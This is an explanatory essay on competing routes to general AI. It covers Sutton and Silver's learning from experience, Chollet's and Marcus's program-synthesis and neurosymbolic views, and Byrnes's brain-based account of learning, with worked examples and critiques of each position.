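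Supporters of language models often cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" in their favour, because nobody programs grammar into a language model and developers improve it largely by using more computing power. Sutton partly agrees. He calls language models a positive example of the lesson because they made enormous scaling possible, but a negative one because they depend on human text, and the internet contains a limited amount of it. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

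Both sides can claim the lesson because "human knowledge" can mean rules that programmers write into a system or data that people have produced. Language models contain very few such rules but an enormous amount of human data. The essay was mostly about the rules, so someone could reasonably reject extending it to text.

When Patel asked why researchers couldn't start with a language model and then add experience, Sutton said that this didn't have to be a bad approach in principle. He said that in practice people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge, though he admitted that he was speculating about why. AlphaGo complicates this claim. It learned from human games first and still beat the best human players. Within two years, its developers dropped the human games and built a stronger system, so starting with human data did not lock them in. Sutton also told Patel that the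 lesson is an observation about one period in history and need not hold for the next 70 years.

Developers might escape the limits of the internet by having programs or models generate synthetic training data. Sutton calls this "a big mistake" because of what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator in it, so nobody can teach an agent everything in advance. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, who aren't in any dataset. Javed gave the example of a drone that has to navigate by echoes, like a bat. Experts would have to work out what the training data should look like before anyone could generate it.

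Sonya Huang of Sequoia objected that several newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that their engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it, and that he would rather the agent did this itself. He thus accepts that simulation works when a company can afford enough engineers, and his remaining objections are the cost and the problems that nobody has simulated yet.

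### OaK, and how an agent might learn to open a door

Sutton's alternative begins with a stream of sensations, actions and rewards that continues for the agent's whole life. Everything the agent knows is a claim about that stream, such as what will follow if it turns a handle, so it can keep checking its knowledge against what happens. The agent has four parts:

- Perception works out what situation the agent is in.
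- The policy chooses what to do in that situation.
- The value function estimates how much reward lies ahead.
- The transition model, Sutton's term for a world model, predicts what each action will lead to.

The value function allows the agent to learn from rewards that come late. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching its charger in the next room and loses 0.1 for every second it takes. It is standing at a closed door, a situation s whose value V(s) it estimates at 4. It spends a second turning the handle and the door moves. The robot estimates the value of this new situation, s′, at 7. Temporal-difference learning, one of the methods that made Sutton's name, compares the estimates:

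error = r + V(s′) − V(s) = −0.1 + 7 − 4 = 2.9.

Here r is the reward for that second. Because the error is positive, the robot becomes more likely to turn the handle next time, although it hasn't reached the charger yet. The robot also raises V(s) by a fraction of the error, called the step size. With a step size of 0.1, V(s) goes from 4 to 4.29. Sutton thinks people work towards distant goals in much the same way. The founder of a company may wait ten years for a payout, but each sign of progress raises the founder's estimate of the chance of success, and that increase rewards the work that led to it.

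OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, is Sutton's plan for a complete agent of this kind. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave, lists three special features. The first is that every component learns continually.

The second is that each weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. With one step size for the whole network, a large value overwrites old knowledge and a small one makes learning slow. Suppose the door handle sticks in damp weather, while the door stays in the same place. The weights that track the handle should change quickly, and those that record the door's position should hardly change. The agent learns the step sizes by "online cross-validation", which roughly means using each new experience to test what it learned from earlier ones. A weight's step size can grow if recent changes to that weight improved the new prediction, and should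 shrink if they made it worse.

The third feature is a cycle in which the agent forms its own abstractions. For the robot it might go like this:

1. **Feature.** From its camera images the robot constructs a number that is high when the door is open. Nobody has told it that there are such things as doors.
2. **Subtask.** It sets itself the problem of making that number high.
3. **Option.** By trial and error it learns a way of behaving, together with a rule for when to stop. In this case it grasps the handle, turns it and pushes until the door is open.
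4. **Model.** It learns what the option leads to. After about 8 seconds, the door is open 90% of the time.
5. **Planning.** It uses this model to compare routes, without working through every movement of its arm.

Suppose the charger is 4 seconds away once the door is open, and the robot could instead take a corridor that gets it there in 40 seconds. If the door opens, the robot ends up with 10 − 1.2 = 8.8. If it doesn't, the robot has wasted 8 seconds and still has to take the corridor, which leaves 5.2. Trying the door is therefore worth 0.9 × 8.8 + 0.1 × 5.2 = 8.44 on average, and the corridor alone is worth 6. If the hinge rusts and the option works only 20% of the time, the average falls to 5.92 and the corridor becomes the better choice. The robot can discover this because its model keeps learning. With fixed weights and no other memory, it would keep trying the door.

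The agent can then build new features on the old ones. A new feature such as "in the kitchen" could become the next subtask, with opening the door as a single step towards it. LeCun's stacked JEPAs serve a similar purpose, but their top level sets subgoals for the level below, while Sutton's agent invents its own subtasks and learns a skill for each.

The example leaves out the hardest part, which is how the robot came up with "the door is open" rather than one of the countless useless features it could have constructed. Sutton told Patel that no existing method is good at making what a system learns in one situation carry over to others. Researchers try different things until they find a representation that generalises. A few automated techniques exist, but modern deep learning uses none of them. When Patel said that coding agents were getting better at choosing good designs, Sutton credited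 the people who had adjusted the agents.

Training a network on something new also often destroys what it knew before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton now calls this "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. He is less optimistic about deep learning as a whole. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current methods "weak and inefficient" and saying they need "fundamentally new ideas". So OaK depends on advances that he says nobody has made yet, including the good generalisation he finds missing in language models. In Amii's summary, he outlines OaK, refers to other work for its parts, and reports no experiment with a complete agent.

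Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto to pursue these ideas. They eventually want to build an agent with a trillion parameters that keeps learning while using about 20 watts, roughly as much power as a human brain uses.

### The "era of experience"

In their joint paper, Silver and Sutton argue that learning from human data is running out of room in mathematics, coding and science. Developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the data that could still improve a strong model. And no existing text contains the theorems and technologies that people have yet to discover. The authors propose agents that differ from the language models of early 2025 in four ways:

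| | Language models of early 2025 | Proposed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Length of experience | Short conversations, with little carried over | One stream lasting months or years |
| Actions and observations | Mostly text exchanged with a user | Software, sensors, telescopes, laboratory robots |
| Rewards | An expert's opinion of the answer | Measured consequences |
| Reasoning | Imitates human thought | Any form of thought that works, tested against the world |

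The change to rewards matters most to their argument. If an expert rates a cake recipe by reading it, the agent can never do better than the expert's judgement, because the expert will mark down a good idea that looks wrong. But if somebody bakes the cake and reports how it tasted, the agent learns from the result. Silver and Sutton call this a grounded reward, and it can still come from a person, as long as that person is reporting a consequence.

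A general assistant can't rely on one fixed reward, so Sutton and Silver suggest that a neural network choose the reward to suit the user. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust the combination according to how satisfied the user later is. This could work for fitness, where the measurements arrive daily. It looks much harder for another of their examples, an agent rewarded according to carbon dioxide levels, because those levels change slowly and depend on the actions of billions of people. The agent would learn very little about which of its own actions had helped.

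They also argue that an agent trained on human thought 5,000 years ago would have explained physical events by spirits, that one trained 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics, and that only experiments could have taken either further. This is a good argument for experiments, but the people who overturned those ideas had usually learned them first, which supports combining inherited knowledge with experience more than it supports starting from nothing.

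The paper proposes combining human data with learning from experience. Its main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton say that an agent could use a language model's computations to choose actions or simulate their results. They describe today's technology, with the right algorithms, as a "sufficiently powerful foundation". Five months later, Sutton told Patel that language models start in the wrong place.

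Both men wrote the paper, so we can't tell from it which of them wanted those passages, but Silver's own work suggests he was more willing to build on language models. He helped develop AlphaProof, and he played a central part in building Google's Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*.

### Ineffable Intelligence

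Silver's current company, Ineffable Intelligence in London, leaves much less room for that mixture. It aims to build what he calls a "superlearner". Sequoia Capital's *Ineffable Intelligence* describes this as a system that discovers all its knowledge from its own experience, from basic movements to major intellectual breakthroughs, without relying on human data. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, sum up the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." Both pages come from a lead investor, so they may exaggerate the break from human data. If they are accurate, Silver no longer starts from human data, as AlphaProof did.

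Sutton has softened his position a little. He said on Sequoia's podcast that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and he estimates that language models cover roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Silver may now be about equally reluctant to build on language models, though in 2025 Silver seemed more willing.

Silver describes his goal as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses people in every meaningful way, which is more than AGI requires. Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026), citing the company's blog, reports that he has called the project his life's work and promised to give any money he makes from it to charity.

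Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026). The round broke the European seed-round record that LeCun's company had set the month before. Sequoia and Lightspeed led it, and Nvidia, Google and the UK's Sovereign AI Fund took part. Google Cloud has agreed to supply the computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026).

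That September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that six people had joined the company with the title of cofounder. Four came from DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. One of the three, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Kahn takes his hiring as a sign that the company will automate some of its own research, which would be a direct application of the bitter lesson.

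FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* forecasts a first public result in early 2028, at the median, most likely from games or simulated environments. Success there would extend Silver's earlier work but provide little evidence about whether the method works outside a simulator.

### Why they expect it to work

Sutton draws much of his confidence from animals. A squirrel learns its way around a complicated world with no text and no teacher, so learning from experience can produce capable behaviour. But evolution shaped the squirrel's brain, body and rewards over a very long time. A company that builds AI without human data needs a substitute for what evolution provided, perhaps a good learning algorithm and a lot of computing power, and nobody knows how much computing power it will need.

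The strongest engineering evidence is AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself. It found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. Sutton, who plays chess, admires its patient sacrifices of pieces for a better position. Both men think AlphaZero shows that human examples can hold a system back.

It shows this for games. AlphaZero had the exact rules, could play millions of games quickly, and always found out who had won. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this kind "did not leap the gap" from simulators with clear rewards to open-ended problems, and that the field turned to human data because it gave systems much greater breadth. Patel passed on a related worry from the philosopher Toby Ord that MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, had to train separately for each game, so although the method was general, each trained system was specialized.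 Sutton replied that MuZero's makers had never tried to build one agent for all the games. He said that a person lives in a single world in which chess and video games are just different situations. That is a fair account of MuZero's purpose, but it leaves Silver and Sutton without an example of a single agent that learned broadly in this way.

Their third reason is that these methods improve with computation. AlphaZero got better with a larger network, more games and more time per move. In Go, more computing power also produces more experience, because a faster computer plays more games, but a physical robot can open a door only so many times a day. Sutton has two answers. An agent can practise inside the world model it has learned, correcting the model whenever the real door behaves differently. One digital agent can also copy what another has learned, so each robot would not have to start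 from scratch. Both would help with tasks like opening doors, which are common and quick to test. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a drug trial still takes months or years, however much computing power the agent has.

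## Programs and symbols: François Chollet and Gary Marcus

AlphaZero played millions of games of chess to reach its strength, while a person can learn to play decently in a few hundred. François Chollet thinks that difference is better evidence about intelligence than the result of a match between them. In his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Chollet and the psychologist Gary Marcus want AI to use explicit programs, rules and symbols, which play little part in LeCun's or Sutton's designs.

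### Intelligence as efficiency

Simplified, Chollet's measure is the average, over many tasks, of

(skill reached × generalization difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalization difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system was prepared for. It is zero if the system's builders gave it the answers. Chollet measures the quantities in his formula as information, using the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No general method can compute these lengths, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring a particular machine.

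Suppose a person and a program both learn an invented card game, and neither starts with any useful knowledge. The person wins 70% of matches after 20 practice games, and the program wins 90% after 2 million. The program is the better player, but the person learned more efficiently. Dividing win rate by practice games gives 0.7 / 20 = 0.035 for the person and 0.9 / 2,000,000 = 0.00000045 for the program, so by this measure the person was about 78,000 times as efficient. If someone now changes the rules so that the lowest card wins, the person will probably adapt within a few games, while the program may need another million games.

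Chollet's example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at champion level after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could use only a few of the game's characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it within days. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's puzzle tests, says that unlimited training data lets developers "buy" skill. It defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. A machine that did every human job would not count as AGI under this definition if it needed an enormous dataset for each one.

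The measure is harder to apply to a language model. A model can often play an invented card game after reading the rules once, but it has already read trillions of tokens, and those count against it in the formula. Evolution gives people a head start too, though Chollet replies that it is small. He lists a basic grasp of objects, numbers, geometry and goal-directed behaviour, and tries to build puzzles that require nothing else. Psychologists might dispute the list. Since developers rarely publish their training data, outsiders also can't calculate how much experience a model needed.

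Researchers often use cost as a substitute measure of efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on Chollet's tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. But the cost of solving a puzzle doesn't include what the system had to learn before it saw the puzzle, which is what Chollet cares about most.

### What Chollet thinks language models do

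Chollet calls a language model "a big curve fit to a very large dataset", in a remark Willison quotes on his weblog. A curve drawn through a set of measurements is usually reliable between the points but often unreliable beyond them. Chollet thinks a language model likewise stores patterns from its training text and combines them, which works for tasks close to that text. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building a road to somewhere new.

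Chollet's evidence includes the way developers fix models' mistakes. In the "Future of AI" chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he says that more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing models' failures and writing better answers. He compares this to whack-a-mole, because a small change in wording can make a repaired prompt fail again. Suppose a model says that a kilo of feathers weighs the same as two kilos of steel, because its training data includes the trick question in which both weigh one kilo. Its developers can correct that answer without improving how the model compares weights.

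Chollet's objection to pretraining alone applies better to the early chatbots than to current models. According to The Decoder, he treats 2024 as a turning point because systems then began to adapt to each new problem while working on it. He counts long chains of reasoning as a form of this adaptation, and accepts that they brought real progress on his first set of puzzles.

Chollet still doubts that later successes show much intelligence. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatic summary of a 2026 interview, he thinks that coding agents do well because tests give them a reliable reward, and that they haven't necessarily become better at handling novelty. That may be true, but it makes his view harder to refute, since he could attribute success in any field with checkable answers to training rather than intelligence. The fair test is to give a system an unfamiliar task and measure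 how much practice it needs, as his newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is meant to do.

### Searching for a program

Chollet distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. One is recognising that things look alike, as when a neural network recognises a cat it has never seen. The other is recognising that things have the same structure even when they look different. For example, a program a few lines long can sort any list, whether of ten names or ten million prices. Deep learning is good at the first kind and, Chollet argues, poor at the second.

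Program synthesis means searching for a computer program that fits given examples or a specification. The puzzle below is much like an easy one from Chollet's tests. B is a blue square, R is a red one and a dot is an empty one.

```
Example 1              Example 2

B . .      . . R       . B .      . R .
B B .  ->  . R R       . . .  ->  . . .
. . .      . . .       B . .      . . R
```

Suppose the solver has 20 operations, such as "rotate", "flip left to right", "slide everything to the right-hand edge" and "turn blue into red". Sliding the squares and turning them red fits the first example, and so does flipping the grid and turning the squares red. The second example rules out sliding, because the square in the top row stays in the middle. The solver keeps the flipping program and runs it on a new grid.

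This program has only two steps, so the solver has to check at most 20² = 400 candidates. For n steps there are 20ⁿ:

| Steps in the program | Candidates with all 20 operations | Candidates with 4 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 16 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 256 |
| 6 | 64 million | 4,096 |
| 8 | 25.6 billion | 65,536 |
| 10 | 10.2 trillion | About 1 million |

The last column shows how much a learned guide can narrow the search. A neural network trained on many puzzles might detect that the shapes have moved and the blue has gone, and suggest the four operations named above. At a million candidates a second, checking every ten-step program would take almost four months with all 20 operations and about one second with those four.

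But the guide can leave out an operation that the solution needs. If it has a 5% chance of missing each one, the search will include a solution with four different operations only 81% of the time. A more careful system would rank the operations and try the unlikely ones later.

Chollet also wants the system to keep a library of what it discovers. It could save "flip and turn red" as a 21st operation. A later four-step solution that includes this pair would then take three steps, and the solver would check up to 21³ = 9,261 candidates of that length instead of 160,000. Each saved operation adds an option at every step, but the library still reduces the total search if the system often reuses what it has saved.

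The example assumes that somebody has supplied useful operations. Microsoft Research notes that writing the rules for such systems takes a lot of engineering and that the search may still be exponentially slow. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* that the rules also may not transfer to other subjects. Flipping and recolouring don't help diagnose an illness, and nobody knows what the equivalent operations for diagnosis would be.

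In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how far search can go without neural networks. Their program, AlexNot, looks for programs that compress the examples, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with a purely neural system, it scored 31.53% on a contest leaderboard. These results are good evidence that search can work with little compute and can add something to a neural network. They don't show that search is essential, and the strongest language models have done far better on these puzzles.

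### What Ndea has said and shown

Chollet left Google after ten years to found Ndea with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, The Decoder reported in *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. Ndea's launch text, as copied on the jobs site Zero G Talent, calls program synthesis and deep learning "equally important" and says program synthesis in 2025 looked much like deep learning around 2012, just before deep learning grew rapidly.

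By April 2026 the aim sounded more radical. In a post on X, Ndea quoted Chollet saying the laboratory was building "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", with a method called symbolic descent. Chollet wants to replace the trained network with the shortest symbolic program that explains the data. He expects such a program to need less data and generalize better, because a short program has less room to store coincidental patterns.

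The name "symbolic descent" refers to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small changes to their weights. Programs rarely allow such small changes. In the grid puzzle there is nothing halfway between "flip" and "slide", and a program with one wrong step may look no better than one with two. Symbolic descent would need another way to measure progress toward a correct program. Chollet has described what he wants from the method in more detail than how it works.

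According to Summify's summary, Chollet also suggested that the code for AGI might be under 10,000 lines long. The code would work on a large knowledge base, though, so most of the difficulty might lie in acquiring the knowledge. The same summary puts the approach's chance of success at around 10% to 15%. Chollet evidently thinks the approach is unlikely to work but that too few people are trying it.

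Y Combinator's directory page *Ndea* lists a team of 15 and says that the laboratory wants to build a "factory" for scientific advances. The laboratory's public output includes the program-synthesis podcast *Abstract Synthesis* and Bonnet's part in the paper with Macfarlane. That paper uses neural networks to interpret the programs, so that gradients can help with the search. This addresses a weakness of program synthesis, but it is some way from the alternative to deep learning that Chollet describes, and further still from a general AI scientist.

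### Marcus on generalization

Gary Marcus's interest in symbols comes from studying how children learn. He is a professor emeritus at New York University, and the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Gary Marcus* introduces him as the founder of Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company that Uber bought in 2016. In *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, Marcus says the core weakness of neural networks is distribution shift, which means that the cases a system handles in use differ from those it was trained on. He says he has been writing about this problem for nearly 30 years.

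One of Marcus's examples from the 1990s needs only a tiny network. Researchers train it to return the same four-digit binary number it receives, so 0110 gives 0110 and 1010 gives 1010. All the training numbers are even, which means they end in 0. When the researchers then enter 1111, a person infers that the output matches the input and answers 1111. The network outputs 1110 because it learned each digit separately, and the last one had always been 0.

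The person has used a variable, a placeholder x that can stand for anything, and the rule "output x". Marcus argues that ordinary neural networks don't reliably represent such rules, so they can do well on familiar cases without having learned the general rule. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar argument about systematicity, for example that anyone who understands "Anna loves Ben" also understands "Ben loves Anna". A neural network may learn this too, but its design doesn't guarantee it.

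The binary example doesn't carry over directly to language models, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text and so doesn't have to learn the last digit separately. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, even in random sequences. This works much like a variable. Marcus can still argue that the mechanism isn't reliable enough, but that is a claim about error rates, which can fall.

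He also argues that language models don't store proper records of individuals. A database has one entry for each person, with a field for place of birth. A language model spreads such facts across its weights, where they can blend with facts about similar people. Marcus's example is that ChatGPT called the actor Harry Shearer British, though he was born in Los Angeles. He thinks the model mixed Shearer up with the many British comedians in its training text. In 2022, however, Kevin Meng and colleagues found places in a language model where they could change a single fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. So models do store some facts about individuals, but nothing ensures that a model uses the right one when it answers.

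### The Apple study and its critics

Marcus says a June 2025 Apple study confirmed that his argument holds for reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four kinds of puzzle. They chose puzzles because they could make each one harder without changing its rules.

The best known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks take 127 moves and ten take 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers, rearranging blocks, and getting pairs of people across a river in a small boat.

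On easy puzzles, the reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones and sometimes did worse. They were clearly better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds solved none. Near that point the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had room for more. They failed at about the same size even when the researchers put the complete method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. This result supports Marcus most, because someone who can follow a general rule should be able to apply it once told.

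Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that the test required models to write out every move, and that some had written that they were stopping because the list was too long. He also noticed that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the study had marked models wrong for not solving it. When he asked instead for a short program to print the moves, models did well on the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but his point about the river puzzle is correct.

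The output limit explains only some of the failures. If each move takes about ten tokens, a ten-disk solution takes about 10,000, well within the models' limit of about 64,000. Solutions would exceed the limit only from about 13 disks, which take 8,191 moves, and the models had already failed with fewer disks.

A follow-up study, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, and they still had trouble at around eight disks. On river puzzles that did have solutions, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. (Puzzles of that size need a boat for at least four, and then one repeating pattern works for any number of pairs, so they are easier than they sound.)

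Even a model that knows the rule can fail at long puzzles, because a small error rate at each step compounds, as in LeCun's argument about long answers. Marcus accepts that people make slips too, but answers that ordinary computer programs don't, and that AGI should be at least as dependable as they are. So the study is good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out long, exact procedures by writing out each step, but weaker evidence that they hadn't understood the procedures.

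Marcus also cites a paper from Arizona State University that calls such reasoning a "mirage". Researchers there trained very small models on invented letter puzzles and found that the models' reasoning broke down when the type of task, its length or its format changed. They knew exactly what the models had seen in training, which outsiders don't know about commercial models. But a very small model may fail where a large one trained on varied text would not.

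### The neurosymbolic remedy

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. In "The Next Decade in AI" (2020), Marcus called for hybrid systems of this kind that would reason with a large store of abstract and causal knowledge and keep models of the particular people and things they were dealing with. He still recommends the article for its alternative to scaling language models.

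AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, shows how the combination can work. A symbolic engine uses the rules of geometry to deduce everything it can from the facts of a problem. Many problems also require an addition to the diagram, such as an extra point or line. The engine has no way to pick out a helpful one from the endless possibilities, so a small language model suggests one.

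Take a triangle ABC in which AB and AC have the same length. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal:

1. The engine deduces what it can and doesn't reach the goal.
2. The language model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now finds that triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides: AB and AC, BD and CD, and AD, which they share.
4. The triangles are therefore congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal.

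A useless suggestion from the language model only wastes time, because every step of the proof comes from the engine. DeepMind trained the model on 100 million computer-generated examples, without any human proofs. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, close to the average for a gold medallist. The engine solved 14 without the language model's suggestions. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, cite AlphaGeometry as a case in which formal rules turn reasoning into a search that a machine can check at every step.

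Geometry suits this method unusually well because people agreed on its rules long ago, whereas nobody has a complete set of rules for running a hospital or bringing up a child. A symbolic engine guarantees that a finished proof is correct, but it isn't necessary even for Olympiad geometry problems. The language models that reached gold-medal standard in 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a separate geometry engine.

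Belova and colleagues would use symbols mainly in training. They suggest building a map of the facts in a field, such as which drugs affect which enzymes, and generating practice questions from it. A question might require three linked facts, and the map would supply the correct answer. A small language model trained on such questions would learn to combine facts within that field. Belova and colleagues imagine many of these specialized models working together, which they think would make a single general machine unnecessary. Someone would still have to build the maps, and much of what experts know is hard to write down as linked facts.

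### Does a model that runs code already qualify?

A language model with a code interpreter can solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. It writes a few lines of Python, and the interpreter runs them to print more than a million correct moves. Marcus counts this as neurosymbolic AI. In 2025 he argued that o3 and Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated his position, because both models did better when they could use such tools.

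Supporters of language models can reply that if a model with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic, then the leading companies already build neurosymbolic systems and got there by improving language models. Marcus's objection would then apply only to language models without tools.

He would have to reply that an interpreter supplies only part of what he wants. The program is symbolic, but the language model still determines what the program says, when it runs and whether its result is accepted. If the model writes a program for the wrong problem, the computer will still run it exactly as written. Running code also doesn't give the model a dependable record of the people and things it has to deal with. In AlphaGeometry the symbolic engine checks the neural network's suggestions, whereas in a coding agent the neural network controls how the symbolic tools are used. The difference is real, but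 nobody has shown that AGI requires AlphaGeometry's arrangement.

Chollet distinguishes program synthesis, as Ndea pursues it, from code generation. A coding agent uses a huge neural network to write a program that somebody asked for. Ndea wants the system to store what it has learned as a program instead of a neural network.

### Why they expect AGI, and how they differ

Chollet expects AGI because he thinks the main ingredients already exist. Neural networks recognise patterns and computer programs follow exact rules, and he thinks intelligence is largely a combination of the two. He also believes that intelligence rests on a few simple principles that people can discover. The comparison with deep learning in 2012 is encouraging if program synthesis grows in the same way, but many other promising methods never grew like that.

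Marcus argues more from the human mind. People learn from experience and can also follow a rule they have just heard, so one physical system can do both. He sees no reason why a machine couldn't, and he complains that the industry has put nearly all its money into one half of the problem. His argument supports the possibility of AGI well, but it is weaker support for his particular remedy, because the brain is made of neurons and may not contain anything like the separate symbolic engine in AlphaGeometry.

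Chollet and Marcus disagree most about how much people should build into a system. Chollet wants to start with very little and let the system discover its own abstractions. Marcus thinks children are born with a good deal of structure, and he would give machines a large store of knowledge about space, time, causes and other people. His approach is much closer than Chollet's to what Sutton warns against in "The Bitter Lesson". Marcus reports that Sutton thanked him in September 2025 for his criticisms of language models and agreed with them, but the two men can hardly agree about what to build instead.

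Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", has a related programme called OpenCog Hyperon. Its central component is the Atomspace, a large network of symbols that holds facts, goals and programs in a common form. Logical reasoning, evolutionary program search and neural networks all read from it and write to it, so one method can help where another fails. A language model can be one component among many. Because the Atomspace stores the system's programs as well as its facts, the system can also examine and rewrite its own methods. Goertzel expects general intelligence to come from the interaction of these parts, but Hyperon has no published result as striking as AlphaGeometry's to show that they work better together.

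## Learning algorithms modelled on the brain: Steven Byrnes and Jeff Hawkins

Chollet hopes to find a short program that can learn almost anything. Steven Byrnes thinks the human brain already contains something like it, although nobody knows how it works. Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, studies the brain's algorithms because he expects AGI to use similar ones. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm before turning to neuroscience, also believes that one algorithm accounts for most of the brain's intelligence. He thinks he knows its main principles, and a project he started has built a system based on them.

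### The cortex as a learning algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, a post from June 2025, Byrnes describes the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. In his view, the areas for vision and speech run nearly the same algorithm and differ mainly in the data they receive.

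Some experiments support this. When researchers rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that part learned to respond to images. In people who have been blind since early childhood, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille. But cortical areas differ in their cells and connections, and they end up in much the same places in everyone, so genes must provide some structure in advance.

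Byrnes also argues from the size of the genome. It has only about 25,000 genes, which have to build the rest of the body as well as the brain. The genome has about 3 billion letters, worth two bits each, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Even if the whole genome were used to specify those connections, it would have one bit for every 16,000 or so. It can't specify them one by one, so most of what an adult knows has to come from learning. Humans also went on to invent farming, science and rockets with the same brain design.

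The cortex doesn't do this alone. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to use model-based RL, which means learning from rewards with the help of a world model. In his account of the brain, the cortex learns the model, while older structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the rewards. Suppose a small child tastes a strawberry:

1. Inborn circuits respond to the sweetness with a reward. The child doesn't have to learn to like sugar.
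2. The cortex, which is always learning what follows what, links the sight of strawberries with the taste.
3. The next day the child sees a bowl of strawberries on a high shelf and imagines pushing a chair over to it.
4. Other circuits, which have learned to estimate future reward, rate this plan highly, and the child tries it.
5. If the chair tips over, the pain acts as a negative reward, and the cortex corrects its model of chairs.

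Sutton's proposed agent has much the same parts. But Sutton wants to work out the learning methods from general principles, while Byrnes expects the crucial one to resemble whatever the cortex does.

### Language models as imitators

Byrnes thinks language models get their abilities in a very different way from people. If the training text has sentence X after context Y, pretraining makes the model more likely to write X after Y. A person who hears a baffling sentence usually says "huh?" and tries to work out what the speaker meant, rather than starting to repeat it in similar situations. People also learn to predict what others would say, which Byrnes thinks is useful, but they can then decide whether to say it themselves.

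His other example is Nicaraguan Sign Language. Deaf children who had no shared language created it, with its own grammar, after new schools brought them together around 1980. Byrnes says a language model that had never seen grammatical text would not start producing it. A reader pointed to a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which simulated agents that began with no language developed a simple one to coordinate their actions. Byrnes replied that these agents weren't language models and weren't imitating anybody, so they didn't contradict him. He is right, but the agents were ordinary neural networks, which suggests that agents with a reason to communicate can invent a simple language without a brain-like algorithm.

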